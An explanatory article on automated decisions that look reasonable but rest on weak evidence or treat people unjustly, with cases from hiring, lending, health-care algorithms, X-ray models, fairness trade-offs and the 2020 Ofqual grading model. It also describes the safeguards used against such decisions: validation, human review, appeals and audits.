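# Safeguards against plausible but unsound or unethical automated decisions

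## What makes an automated decision plausible but wrong?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to decide what happens to a person or a case. Banks use it to approve loans, employers to screen job applicants, and public agencies to assess claims for benefits. The software may be a machine-learning model trained on past records or a short list of fixed rules. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, counts both as automated decision-making in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Some automated decisions look reasonable but rest on evidence that does not support them, or treat people in ways that nobody could justify to them. Organisations try to prevent or correct such decisions by testing systems before use, having people check the outputs, hearing appeals and auditing the results.

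### Automated decisions and decision support

An *automated decision* is a decision about a person or case that software makes, or that a person makes mainly by adopting the software's output. *Decision support* is software that scores, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system, such as an employer or a bank, and the *developer* is the organisation that built it. Legal definitions are narrower and vary by country.

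In practice, decision support easily turns into automated decision-making. During 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, contacted 37 employers that it thought likely to use automated hiring tools. Most of those that replied thought the rules on automated decisions probably did not cover them, but the ICO concluded that 16 were likely to be making such decisions, according to the *Introduction* to its March 2026 report on hiring. The ICO had picked likely users, so the figure does not show how common the practice is among all employers.

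Employers that wanted to stay outside those rules needed a person to be meaningfully involved in each decision, which conflicted with the efficiency they wanted from the tools. The ICO's *Key findings* explain that this conflict was most noticeable when employers rejected candidates. One company received around 10,000 applications for 100 roles and put every eligible applicant through a personality assessment. A recruiter who opens only the highest-scoring of those applications has left the software to reject everyone else, even if a person signs off the shortlist. The EDPS therefore recommends that deployers treat a system as if it were deciding alone when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

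### From data to claim to action

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) uses a hiring case to separate the steps that lead from data to the treatment of a person. An employer uses a model to predict how long employees will stay in a job, and it forecasts that one applicant will leave early. Managers read the forecast as a sign that she lacks diligence, and the employer rejects her. Each step needs its own justification, and good evidence for one does not justify the next.

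The forecast is based on the employer's records of past employees. Suppose that 70 of every 100 past employees with records like the applicant's left within a year. To apply that figure to her, the employer has to explain what it counted as leaving, since resignations, dismissals and incomplete records differ. It also has to show that a pattern among people hired through the old recruitment process holds for everyone who now applies. She may also differ from those 100 people in ways that no record captures, such as having left her last two jobs to care for a parent.

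A prediction of how long someone will stay in a job does not show how diligent they are, because nothing in the data measures diligence. How long people stay depends on working conditions and what other jobs are available, so a diligent person may leave early for good reasons. A more accurate model would not solve this problem, because it would only predict departures better.

Even an accurate forecast of how long applicants will stay does not show that rejecting those with low scores improves recruitment. The employer would have to test that policy, ideally against an alternative such as a validated work-sample test, and explain why expected length of stay is an acceptable reason to refuse someone a job.

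An employer could reply that it never needed the word "diligence" and can reject applicants on the forecast alone. Mukundan and colleagues accept that this is a better position, provided the employer then defends the decision on that narrower basis. In their example, the employer would withdraw the claim about character altogether, including from its reason codes and guidance to managers, and would not reject anyone automatically until it had evidence for the policy. They put the burden of proof on the employer because an applicant cannot disprove a hidden trait. Their procedure is still a proposal, and they leave open whether different assessors would apply it consistently.

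*De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank whose software learns from the transactions of customers who did and did not repay their loans. The resulting model estimates a new applicant's chance of repaying. The bank then sets the rule for when to lend, based on its business objectives.

### Wrong outcomes, unsound decisions and unethical decisions

A decision has a wrong outcome when events go against it, as when a bank lends to a customer who then defaults. The decision may still have been a good one, because a well-supported forecast of 90% will be wrong one time in ten. A decision is *unsound* if its evidence or rule does not support it, even if it turns out to be correct. It is *unethical* if it treats someone in a way that the decision-maker cannot justify to them, even if the prediction behind it is accurate. The invented cases below show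 how the two faults combine.

| | Ethical | Unethical |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | A typing test that matches the job shows that an applicant is too slow for it. The software declines the application, states the result and offers a retest. | A well-tested model correctly predicts that an applicant with a disabled child will need more leave than others. The employer rejects him for that reason. |
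| **Unsound** | The software misreads a file and credits an applicant with a certificate that she did not list. She gets an interview and takes nobody else's place. She does in fact hold the certificate, so the decision turns out correct. | A model predicts that an applicant will leave early. The employer takes this as proof that she lacks diligence and rejects her. |

Examples of unsound but ethical decisions are the hardest to find. An unsound decision against someone is usually unethical too, because a lack of good evidence does not justify a refusal to the person refused. Most unsound decisions that wrong nobody either turn out right by luck or err in the person's favor.

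The lower right case could also turn out correct in one sense, because the applicant might take another job and leave it within three months. The employer would still have had no evidence about her diligence. It would probably never find out whether its decision was correct, because employers rarely see how applicants they rejected perform later.

### Why a bad decision can look good

A decision is *plausible* when it looks reasonable to someone who sees only the output, its stated reasons and the system's usual accuracy. High accuracy is probably the most persuasive of these. But if a model is right about 80% of people, that figure doesn't show whether it is right about a particular applicant.

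A model can be accurate overall and still give an unreliable score to one person. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, built two models to predict admission to a selective US university. Both used the same method and kinds of information, but one learned from a single past admissions cycle and the other from two. They scored 86.9 and 87.8 on a standard 100-point measure of how well a model ranks admitted applicants above the rest. But when both models rated 19,545 new applicants from 1 to 10, their ratings differed for 73.2% of applicants, and by at least two points for about 41%. Disagreement was most common in the middle of the range, where the decision is hardest.

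The disagreement did little damage in admissions. Officers saw one of the two scores, picked at random, and seeing the higher one made no measurable difference to who got in. But when an employer automatically rejects everyone below a cut-off, no person reviews the score, so the choice of score can decide who is rejected.

Equally good models also disagree more in some uses than in others. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) describes medical models that give conflicting predictions for the same patient. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) found that similarly accurate models for scoring prisoners' risk of reoffending agreed about individuals much more than the theoretical worst case would suggest. A deployer therefore has to measure the disagreement for its own system.

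A precise score can hide this uncertainty. A 71.3% chance of leaving looks more careful than "likely to leave", but the software would calculate the score to the same decimal place even if the comparison group were badly chosen. The admissions officers saw a single number, with no sign that an equally good model might have produced a different one.

Fluent explanations persuade people even when the answer is wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered factual questions with help from an AI assistant that was wrong half the time. When the assistant cited no sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with its correct answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and with its wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Participants rated the justifications for wrong answers about as highly as those for right ones (5.51 and 5.52 on a seven-point scale). After a wrong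 answer, an explanation cut the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65.3% to 27.6%. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. But *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar effect with 301 participants and models that are now long out of date. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

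Explanations may still help people judge answers a little better. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people science problems that were too hard for them, along with AI answers, half of which were wrong. People who saw an argument for the answer accepted 66.0% of answers, compared with 57.3% for people who saw no explanation. Of the answers they accepted, 43.9% were wrong, compared with 47.3% for people who saw no explanation. With only 25 people in each group, that last difference could be chance.

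An explanation cannot supply a missing fact. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of treatment advice that depends on a patient's medication history when nobody has asked for that history. A well-written paragraph about the job applicant's "pattern of short commitments" has the same gap, because it does not include her reasons for leaving.

Automated hiring tools apply mistaken rules as consistently as sound ones. Consistency is one of their main selling points. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* notes that they let employers handle large numbers of applications "consistently and quickly", and members of the public whom the ICO surveyed accepted that automation can make choices more consistent. This is an advantage over recruiters who judge the same CV differently on different days. But if the software treats short jobs as a sign of low diligence, it will do so for every carer and seasonal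 worker who applies, and no member of staff will be there to make an exception. Agreement between several indicators does not help much, since they may all share the same bias.

Finally, a system may look sound because the people it affects know too little about it to complain. The ICO found that candidates could usually tell that an automated tool was in use but learned little about how it worked. Many employers did not believe they were automating decisions, so they did not tell candidates about the automation or explain its logic and likely consequences. Many did at least have ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision.

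Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit and a notice to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Employers that do not use such tools do not have to post anything, so these numbers do not show how many broke the law, but they suggest that few applicants would have found anything to base a complaint on. A rejected applicant also sees only her own rejection, so she cannot tell whether the software treated similar people the same way.

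### When each safeguard acts

The four main safeguards act at different times. *Validation* means showing, before use and for a stated purpose, that a system's outputs support the decisions based on them. In *human review*, a person checks an output before the decision takes effect. In an *appeal*, the decision is reconsidered afterwards at the request of the person affected. In an *audit*, someone other than those who run the system systematically examines it or a sample of its decisions.

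| When | Safeguard | Who acts | What it could catch in the hiring example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system goes into use | Validation | Developer and deployer | Nothing links a short stay to a lack of diligence |
| After the forecast, before the rejection goes out | Human review | A recruiter who can overrule the software | The CV mentions a period of caring for a parent |
| After the rejection | Appeal | The applicant, then the employer | Facts that were never in the file |
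| At intervals, across many decisions | Audit | Someone outside the team that runs the system | Carers fail the screening far more often than other applicants |

Mukundan and colleagues propose that developers and deployers share responsibility for validation. The developer would supply evidence of what the system can do and where it fails, and the deployer would justify using it on its own applicants and under its own decision rule. The developer's accuracy figures cannot replace that justification, because the developer does not decide what happens to someone with a low score.

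Human review is the last chance to stop a bad decision before it does harm, which is why the EDPS considers oversight at this stage potentially the most consequential. An appeal comes after the harm, and the applicant has to know that there is something to contest. If she does appeal, her account of the career break can show that the employer compared her with the wrong people, although it will not produce a new estimate of how likely she is to leave.

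Audits can find patterns that are not visible in any single file. But they usually examine decisions that have already taken effect, and when auditors check only a sample, they may miss errors in the remaining cases. If an audit finds a fault in the rule itself, the employer has to reopen the other cases decided under that rule, including those of people who never complained.

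## How can an accurate system reason badly?

The employer in the hiring example had a good forecast of who would leave but no evidence about who was diligent. A system can go wrong in this way while still predicting well, because accuracy only measures how closely its outputs match recorded outcomes. To find the fault, an assessor has to ask what the evidence supports. Mukundan and colleagues divide that question into three kinds of validity.

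| | What the evidence has to support | What can break it | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Construct validity** | The meaning people give to the output, so that the system measures what they say it measures | A wrong target or a poor proxy | Length of stay stands in for diligence |
| **Internal validity** | The relationship or interpretation claimed, within the setting studied | Shortcuts and omitted factors | Past employees left because of bad shifts, which the records leave out |
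| **External validity** | The use of that finding for other people, places, times and ways of working | Selective labels, change over time and feedback | The model learned only from people hired through the old process |

Internal validity has a broader meaning here than in statistics, where it mostly concerns cause and effect. One fault can undermine more than one kind of validity.

### The wrong target

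A *proxy* is a measured quantity used in place of the thing that matters. The best-known example of a bad proxy comes from US health care, where hospitals use software to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, which predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. Hospitals treated this prediction as a measure of need.

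The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital with their actual health and costs. The software predicted spending well for both groups. At the median score, care cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the score where the hospital selected patients automatically, which only the top 3% reached, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

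The gap arose because hospitals and doctors spent less on Black patients, on average $1,801 less per year than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the likely reasons are barriers to care, distrust of the health system and bias within it. The software did not use race as an input, so deleting race from the data would have changed nothing. When a simulation replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, the Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

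Doctors could also enrol patients with lower scores, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. The share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been selected at random, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health at each score level had been chosen.

Changing the target worked better. The researchers trained new models with different targets, using the same method and the same hospital's data, and all of them predicted both costs and illness reasonably well. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores.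 A new target that combined health with cost reduced that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

On 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth Group, asking it to prove that the algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it, according to *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* in Becker's Hospital Review.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the software would have passed a conventional check of construct validity, because cost is a reliable measure of how much care people use. That is probably right if the check is about use. But the software would fail a check of whether cost measures *need* equally well in both groups, the comparison that Obermeyer and colleagues made. The assessor therefore has to state what cost is meant to measure before testing whether it does.

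Cost can also be the correct target. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* describes how the US government uses predicted costs to adjust payments to health plans and other organisations covering at least 65 million people. Those payments are supposed to follow expected costs, so cost is not a proxy for something else.

### Shortcuts

A model can have the right target but predict it from the wrong evidence. In *shortcut learning*, it relies on a cue that accompanies the right answer in its training data but has nothing to do with what it should recognise. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained image-recognition models on chest X-rays from two US hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A model trained on X-rays from both scored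 93.1 on new X-rays from the same systems, using the 100-point ranking measure used for the admissions models, but 81.5 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana.

Much of the first score could have come from recognising the hospital. Radiology reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of those from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without examining the lungs, would have scored 86.1. A separate model correctly identified which of the two hospital systems had produced an X-ray in more than 99.9% of cases. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other parts of the image could also be used to identify the hospital.

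To test this explanation, the researchers built training sets that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. When Mount Sinai and NIH both had a pneumonia rate of 5%, the model scored 73.9 on their X-rays and 73.2 on Indiana's. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the scores were 89.9 and 64.1. The stronger shortcut made the model look more accurate on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on, but made it less accurate on Indiana's. The Indiana scores are imprecise because the data contained only 39 pneumonia cases, but the fall from 89.9 to 64.1 is too large to attribute to chance.

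Developers usually test a model on a random part of the dataset that they set aside before training. This shows whether the model has merely memorised its examples, but not whether it relies on a shortcut, because the metal tokens appear in both parts.

Shortcuts are not the only reason strong test results fail to carry over to real use. In a 2026 experiment that Mukundan and colleagues discuss, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios. The chatbots did well on their own, but people who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people who relied on their usual sources. Some users left out important information, the chatbots misunderstood others, and users did not always follow good advice. When tested alone, the chatbots had received a complete description of the case, which patients rarely provide.

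### Omitted factors

A model may also credit one factor with the effect of another that nobody recorded. Suppose that a university uses admission test scores to predict students' later marks. Let Y be a student's university mark, X1 the test score and X2 the quality of the student's school, and suppose that

Y = α + β1·X1 + β2·X2 + ε

where α is a constant and ε covers everything else, averaging zero for every combination of score and school. If the university has no data on schools and fits a straight line to test scores alone, the slope of that line will be

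b1 = β1 + β2·Cov(X1, X2)/Var(X1)

The last ratio is the covariance of test scores and school quality divided by the variance of test scores. It gives the average rise in school quality that goes with one extra test point. If β1 = 2, β2 = 3 and the ratio is 0.5, the fitted slope is 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5.

Among students from equally good schools, each extra test point goes with 2 extra marks at university. Across all students it goes with 3.5, because students with higher scores also tend to have attended better schools. Using the 3.5 figure gives the best straight-line forecast from test scores alone, as long as new applicants resemble past ones. But the figure is misleading about what the test measures. For two applicants from the same school whose scores differ by four points, it predicts a gap of 14 marks, when the average gap would be 8.

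The university makes a worse mistake if it treats a low score from a student at a poor school as a sign of limited potential. The student may have had less chance to learn what the test covers. If the university rejected the student, it would also withhold the teaching that might have closed that gap.

Adding school quality to the model would correct the slope but not necessarily help that student. If two applicants had the same score, the corrected model would predict a lower mark for the one from the weaker school. That prediction might well be more accurate, but it would still not measure either applicant's capacity to learn.

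Developers also cannot solve the problem by adding every variable they can find, because some variables create misleading patterns. Suppose that a firm hires people who have either high test scores or good connections, and that the two are unrelated among applicants. Among its employees, those with good connections will tend to have lower scores, because anyone with low scores needed connections to be hired. An analyst who studied only employees might wrongly conclude that well-connected people tend to have less ability.

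### People whose outcomes nobody sees

Employers see job performance only for the people they hire, and banks see repayment only from the people they lend to. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, where a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

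The invented figures below are for a bank whose software accepts everyone it expects to repay and rejects everyone else.

| Applicants | Software's forecast | Would repay | Forecast correct | Can the bank see this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 accepted | Repays | 570 | 570 (95%) | Yes |
| 400 rejected | Defaults | 280 | 120 (30%) | No |
| All 1,000 | | 850 | 690 (69%) | No |

The bank measures 95% accuracy, but the software is wrong about 70% of the people it rejects. The bank would measure the same 95% if all 400 rejected applicants had been bad risks, making the true accuracy 97%, or if all 400 would have repaid, making it 57%. The bank's repayment records can't show where in that range the true accuracy lies. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that such accuracy figures may be most inflated where they matter most, for instance if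 the people refused bail would not have reoffended.

The bank could try to fill the gap with data on accepted applicants whose records resemble those of rejected ones. If software accepted everyone above a cut-off, there may be few close matches. If people made the earlier decisions, they may have relied on information missing from the records. For example, a judge might release one of two defendants with identical files because his employer came to court to speak for him. His good behaviour on bail is then weak evidence of how the other would have behaved. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) concludes that ignoring such unrecorded factors leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

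A 2025 guideline for lung cancer surgery classed 25.1% of the patients in one study as high-risk, compared with 2.2% under the 2009 version. *Clinical impact of updated cardiopulmonary exercise testing guidelines in lung cancer surgery* could not establish whether the new category predicts complications better, because patients whom the old rules classed as high-risk did not have the operation.

### Change over time and feedback

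Even a model that works well for all of today's applicants may not work for next year's. Statisticians call it *distribution shift* when the mix of cases changes, or when the same facts begin to predict different outcomes. An employer might train its retention model during a recession, when few people dare to resign. Once other jobs become available, equally diligent people with the same records will leave sooner. The model's uncertainty estimates can also become unreliable, so they may not reflect the change.

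The system itself causes some of the change. Applicants learn what the software rewards and adjust their applications, sometimes without becoming better suited to the job. The system also determines whose outcomes the deployer sees, so early mistakes can grow if the deployer retrains the model on those outcomes.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that the error can become as large as the model allows, even when the population never changes. In their example, put in lending terms, every applicant would repay. Nine in ten belong to group A and one in ten to group B. The model has a single adjustable number, which determines how far it scores group B above group A and cannot go below zero. If the bank could see everyone's outcomes, the best setting would be zero, and it would lend to both groups. But if the bank starts with any number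 above zero, it lends only to group B. All of those borrowers repay, so retraining pushes the number up to its maximum, and the bank never sees that group A would have repaid too.

A bank can limit the damage if it knows something about the people it rejects. Valdrighi and colleagues assume the bank can put upper and lower limits on each rejected applicant's chance of repaying, and they train the model against the worst case within those limits. In their lending simulation, the model's results came close to those of a model trained on everyone's outcomes. The guarantee weakens when the bank knows less about rejected applicants.

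### Why more data may not help

Deployers often respond to doubts about a model by collecting more records, which helps when the sample is too small but not when two explanations predict exactly the same records.

Let o stand for everything that an employer has recorded about a person and z for something hidden, such as diligence. Mukundan and colleagues write any theory that connects the two as

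p(o, z) = p(o)·q(z | o)

Here p(o) is how often each kind of record occurs, and q(z | o) is the probability the theory assigns to each level of diligence for someone with that record. Summing p(o) q(z | o) over all levels of diligence gives p(o), whatever q is. One theory might be that most people who leave early are lazy, and another that they are as diligent as anyone else but had bad managers. If both fit the records, a million more records of the same kind will give a more precise estimate of p(o) but won't help us choose between the theories.

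Disease statistics have the same problem. A health agency that counts 1,000 cases may have detected 10% of 10,000 infections or half of 2,000. Testing a random sample of the population would help show which is true, because it would also detect infections in people who had not sought a test.

Experiments can also provide new evidence. In *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out that data from a visa system that considers religion can look identical to data from one that does not. To study a similar question in medicine, they suggest sending doctors two patient profiles that differ only in a name associated with an ethnic group. Such tests can underestimate discrimination because few other aspects of ethnicity are as easy to vary as a name.

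An employer does not always need to know why people leave before it acts. If the cause could be low pay or bad shifts, it can justify reviewing both. But rejecting applicants for a lack of diligence is not justified, because only one possible explanation, that people leave because they lack diligence, would support it.

### Does a prediction need a causal explanation?

Many developers would reply that they only want to predict, which does not require a causal explanation. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes a widely shared view that investigators should give the algorithm all the data they have, because the algorithm will discard whatever does not help.

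For some uses, an accurate system does not have to identify causes. Doctors can diagnose a disease from its symptoms, which are effects of the disease. Software can detect diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, from photographs of the retina. The condition has a clinical definition and visible signs, so ophthalmologists can check the answers directly. An employer could use its retention forecast to estimate how many replacements it will need next year. It would not need to know why people leave, as long as the conditions behind the forecast still hold.

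An accurate prediction is not enough when the deployer wants to know what its own action will achieve. Care programmes for high-risk patients usually rank people by their risk of needing emergency or hospital care, but the patients at highest risk are not always those the programme can help. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, followed 9,266 high-risk patients in Washington State. Some clinics kept ranking patients by risk, while others switched to ranking them by how much the programme would probably reduce their need for such care. The switch was associated with 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patient-months. The size of the effect needs independent confirmation, because the clinics were not chosen at random and some of the researchers worked for the company that ran the programme.

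An accurate system can also reason badly by relying on a cue that exists only because someone has already acted. Zech and colleagues note that X-rays of collapsed lungs often show the chest tube that doctors insert to treat them. A model could learn to look for the tube. It might pass tests at many other hospitals, since they use chest tubes too, and then miss emergency department patients who have a collapsed lung but no tube yet.

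## When is a well-supported decision still unethical?

A deployer's decisions could still wrong people even if it chose the right target, removed every shortcut and learned what became of everyone it rejected. The employer who turns away the father of a disabled child has an accurate forecast of how much leave he will take, but the father should not have to accept that forecast as a reason for rejecting him. Accurate decisions can wrong people in several ways, most of them contested.

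### Correlated features

Suppose a bank finds that applicants from certain postcodes default more often. It holds no data on ethnicity, but most people in those postcodes belong to one ethnic minority, so that minority receives most of the refusals. Deleting the postcode would change little if income and job history follow the same pattern. The bank also cannot remove every trace of ethnicity, because if two groups default at different rates, anything that predicts default also gives some information about which group a person belongs to. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that removing all group information, both across all applicants and separately among those who repay and those who default, leaves nothing that predicts default.

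The bank may answer that it is responding to risk, not ethnicity, and that lending to people who cannot repay harms them too. This is a serious defence if no other model would predict as well with less harm to the minority, but such a model often exists.

Prison staff in Catalonia have used a system called RisCanvi since 2009 to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. An external audit found that its false alarm rate differed significantly between nationals and foreigners. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* describes a search among models of nearly equal accuracy for those with the smallest gaps in error rates between groups. These models had smaller gaps than RisCanvi and were more accurate. They were trained on 17 times as much data, which probably explains part of the improvement, so it may not always be possible to narrow the gaps without losing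 accuracy. Even so, the gaps in RisCanvi were not necessary for its level of accuracy.

### When fairness measures conflict

Reducing the gaps is hard because there are several ways to measure them. Suppose a court gives each of 100 defendants in group A and 100 in group B a score of either 0.8 or 0.2. The scores are *calibrated*, meaning that in both groups, 80% of those who score 0.8 would offend if released, as would 20% of those who score 0.2. The court detains everyone who scores 0.8.

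| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Detained, would have offended | 40 | 16 |
| Detained, would not have offended | 10 | 4 |
| Released, offends | 10 | 16 |
| Released, does not offend | 40 | 64 |
| False positive rate (share of harmless people detained) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (about 6%) |
| False negative rate (share of offenders released) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

A harmless defendant in group A is more than three times as likely to be locked up as one in group B, yet the court can correctly reply that a score of 0.8 means the same in both groups. The dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts, involved the same disagreement. Critics showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than White ones, and its defenders showed that its scores were equally well calibrated for both.

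An identity that Chouldechova published in 2017, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies to a similar example, explains why neither side could win by improving the arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group who would offend, PPV the share of detained people who would have offended, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

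PPV is 0.8 in both groups, so the middle term is 0.25 for both. For group A, where p is 0.5, the formula gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. For group B, where p is 0.32, it gives 0.47 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.06. If p differs between the groups but PPV does not, they cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a more general result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Their three conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that people who would offend have the same average score in both groups, and that people who would not offend also have the same average score in both groups. In the example, the averages differ between the groups, at 0.68 and 0.50 for people who would offend and 0.32 and 0.24 for those who would not. All three conditions can hold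 only if the features predict perfectly or both groups offend at the same rate. They can hold approximately only if one of those exceptions is approximately true. The theorem applies to any method of scoring, including a panel of people.

The remaining unfairness depends on how accurate the scores are. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) shows that for scores calibrated across the whole population, a weighted sum of the three violations equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how differently the groups behave. That measure is group A's share of all offenders minus its share of all non-offenders. In the example, the total is 0.16 × 0.19, or about 0.03. If better evidence moved the scores to 0.9 and 0.1, the mean squared error would fall from 0.16 to 0.09 and the total would shrink by 44%. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged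 only moves unfairness from one measure to another. But the sum is a net figure, so violations in opposite directions can cancel out without anyone being treated better.

The court could equalise false positive rates by treating the groups differently, but it would have to detain 12 of group B's 80 low scorers at random, and about ten of them would be harmless. Nobody in group A would be better off, and the false negative rates would still be 20% and 42.5%. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) examined more realistic adjustments using data from Broward County, Florida, and found that the trade-off between fairness constraints and public safety in release decisions can be large.

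The choice of measure should therefore depend on what the decision does to people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. Equal false negative rates may matter more for a screening test that leads only to a second look. A doctor who applies one cut-off to all patients needs calibrated scores. These are sensible starting points, but people harmed by the other kind of error could still object. Calibrated scores can also mislead if the outcome they predict is a poor proxy. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a score can match arrests in both groups and still exaggerate that group's offending.

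### Judging people by other people's results

Someone who objects to being judged on other people's records would still object if error rates were equal. Mukundan and colleagues argue that judging people this way can make their own conduct and capacity to change count for less than a statistical category. In August 2020, hundreds of thousands of English students received grades decided this way.

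The government had cancelled A levels, the exams that most English students take at 18 to enter university, because of the pandemic. It told the exams regulator, Ofqual, to produce grades that followed a similar pattern to those of previous years. Schools submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved and ranked their students in each subject. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes what happened next.

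For each school and subject, the model started with the grades of recent students. It then adjusted them if this year's group had done better or worse in earlier exams than those students had:

P = c + r(q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's past students who reached a given grade or better. National patterns would predict a share of q for this year's students and p for the past ones. The weight r reflects how many students had earlier results on file. In Ofqual's worked example, 6.7% of past students got the top grade, A*, and the new prediction was 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2) = 7.9%. The school had 35 students, so those ranked first to third got an A*. The model also predicted that 3.1% would fail, so the student ranked 35th failed. The model used earlier exam results only to describe the group, and in a class of this size it did not use the teacher's grade.

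The model lowered 39.1% of the 718,276 A-level grades that schools had submitted: 35.6% by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more. It raised about 2%. Students protested, and on 17 August, within a week of the results, the government withdrew the calculated grades. Each student instead received the higher of the school's grade and the calculated grade, according to *Coronavirus COVID-19 cancellation of GCSEs, AS and A levels in 2020*.

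Ofqual had a good case for adjusting the grades. Without adjustment, the share of A* grades would have risen from 7.7% to 13.9%, and students with cautious teachers would have lost out to those with generous ones. In tests on 2019 data, excluding the smallest classes, the model came within one grade of the actual result for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 subjects. Ofqual judged its accuracy broadly comparable to the consistency of ordinary exam marking, assuming that teachers had ranked their students correctly.

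Group bias does not explain the failure well. The EDPS writes that disadvantaged students' grades were disproportionately lowered. But the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, a review of all four UK grading models, reports that the regulators found no widening of attainment gaps in their analyses. This is a modest standard, since a model can preserve existing gaps without widening them. Private schools also gained because many of their classes were too small for their grades to be adjusted, but Ofqual concluded that its adjustments left these schools with less of an advantage than teachers' grades alone would have.

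Students could do nothing to change their results, and this explains why Ofqual's grades were unacceptable better than the model's errors do. Ofqual knew that the model could give the wrong grades to bright students at schools with a weak record. In his *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee* (2020), Roger Taylor estimated that this affected about 0.2% of grades and said that Ofqual could not tell in advance which ones needed changing. He thought that a better algorithm would not have made the outcome much more acceptable, because a fair process has to let people influence their results by showing what they can do.

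A student who sits an exam supplies the evidence and can change the result by learning more, but the student ranked 35th could not change how earlier students at the school had done. A school's past results are therefore a poor basis for deciding that a particular student has failed, though they are a reasonable one for planning how many teachers it needs. This holds even though all judgment relies on other people's histories, as a defender of statistical grading could point out. An examiner trusts an exam because past students who did well in it knew the subject, and an employer trusts a work sample for the same reason. Mukundan and colleagues accept that interviews and work samples need validation too.

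### When equally accurate models disagree

Some people lose out for reasons unrelated to them or anyone like them. *Predictive multiplicity* occurs when several models predict about equally well but disagree about individuals, as the two admissions models did. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) measured this on COMPAS data by comparing the most accurate simple model of a certain type with others that were almost as accurate. One model that was 1% less accurate gave a different prediction for over 17% of people. For 44%, the prediction depended on which of the competing models the developer chose.

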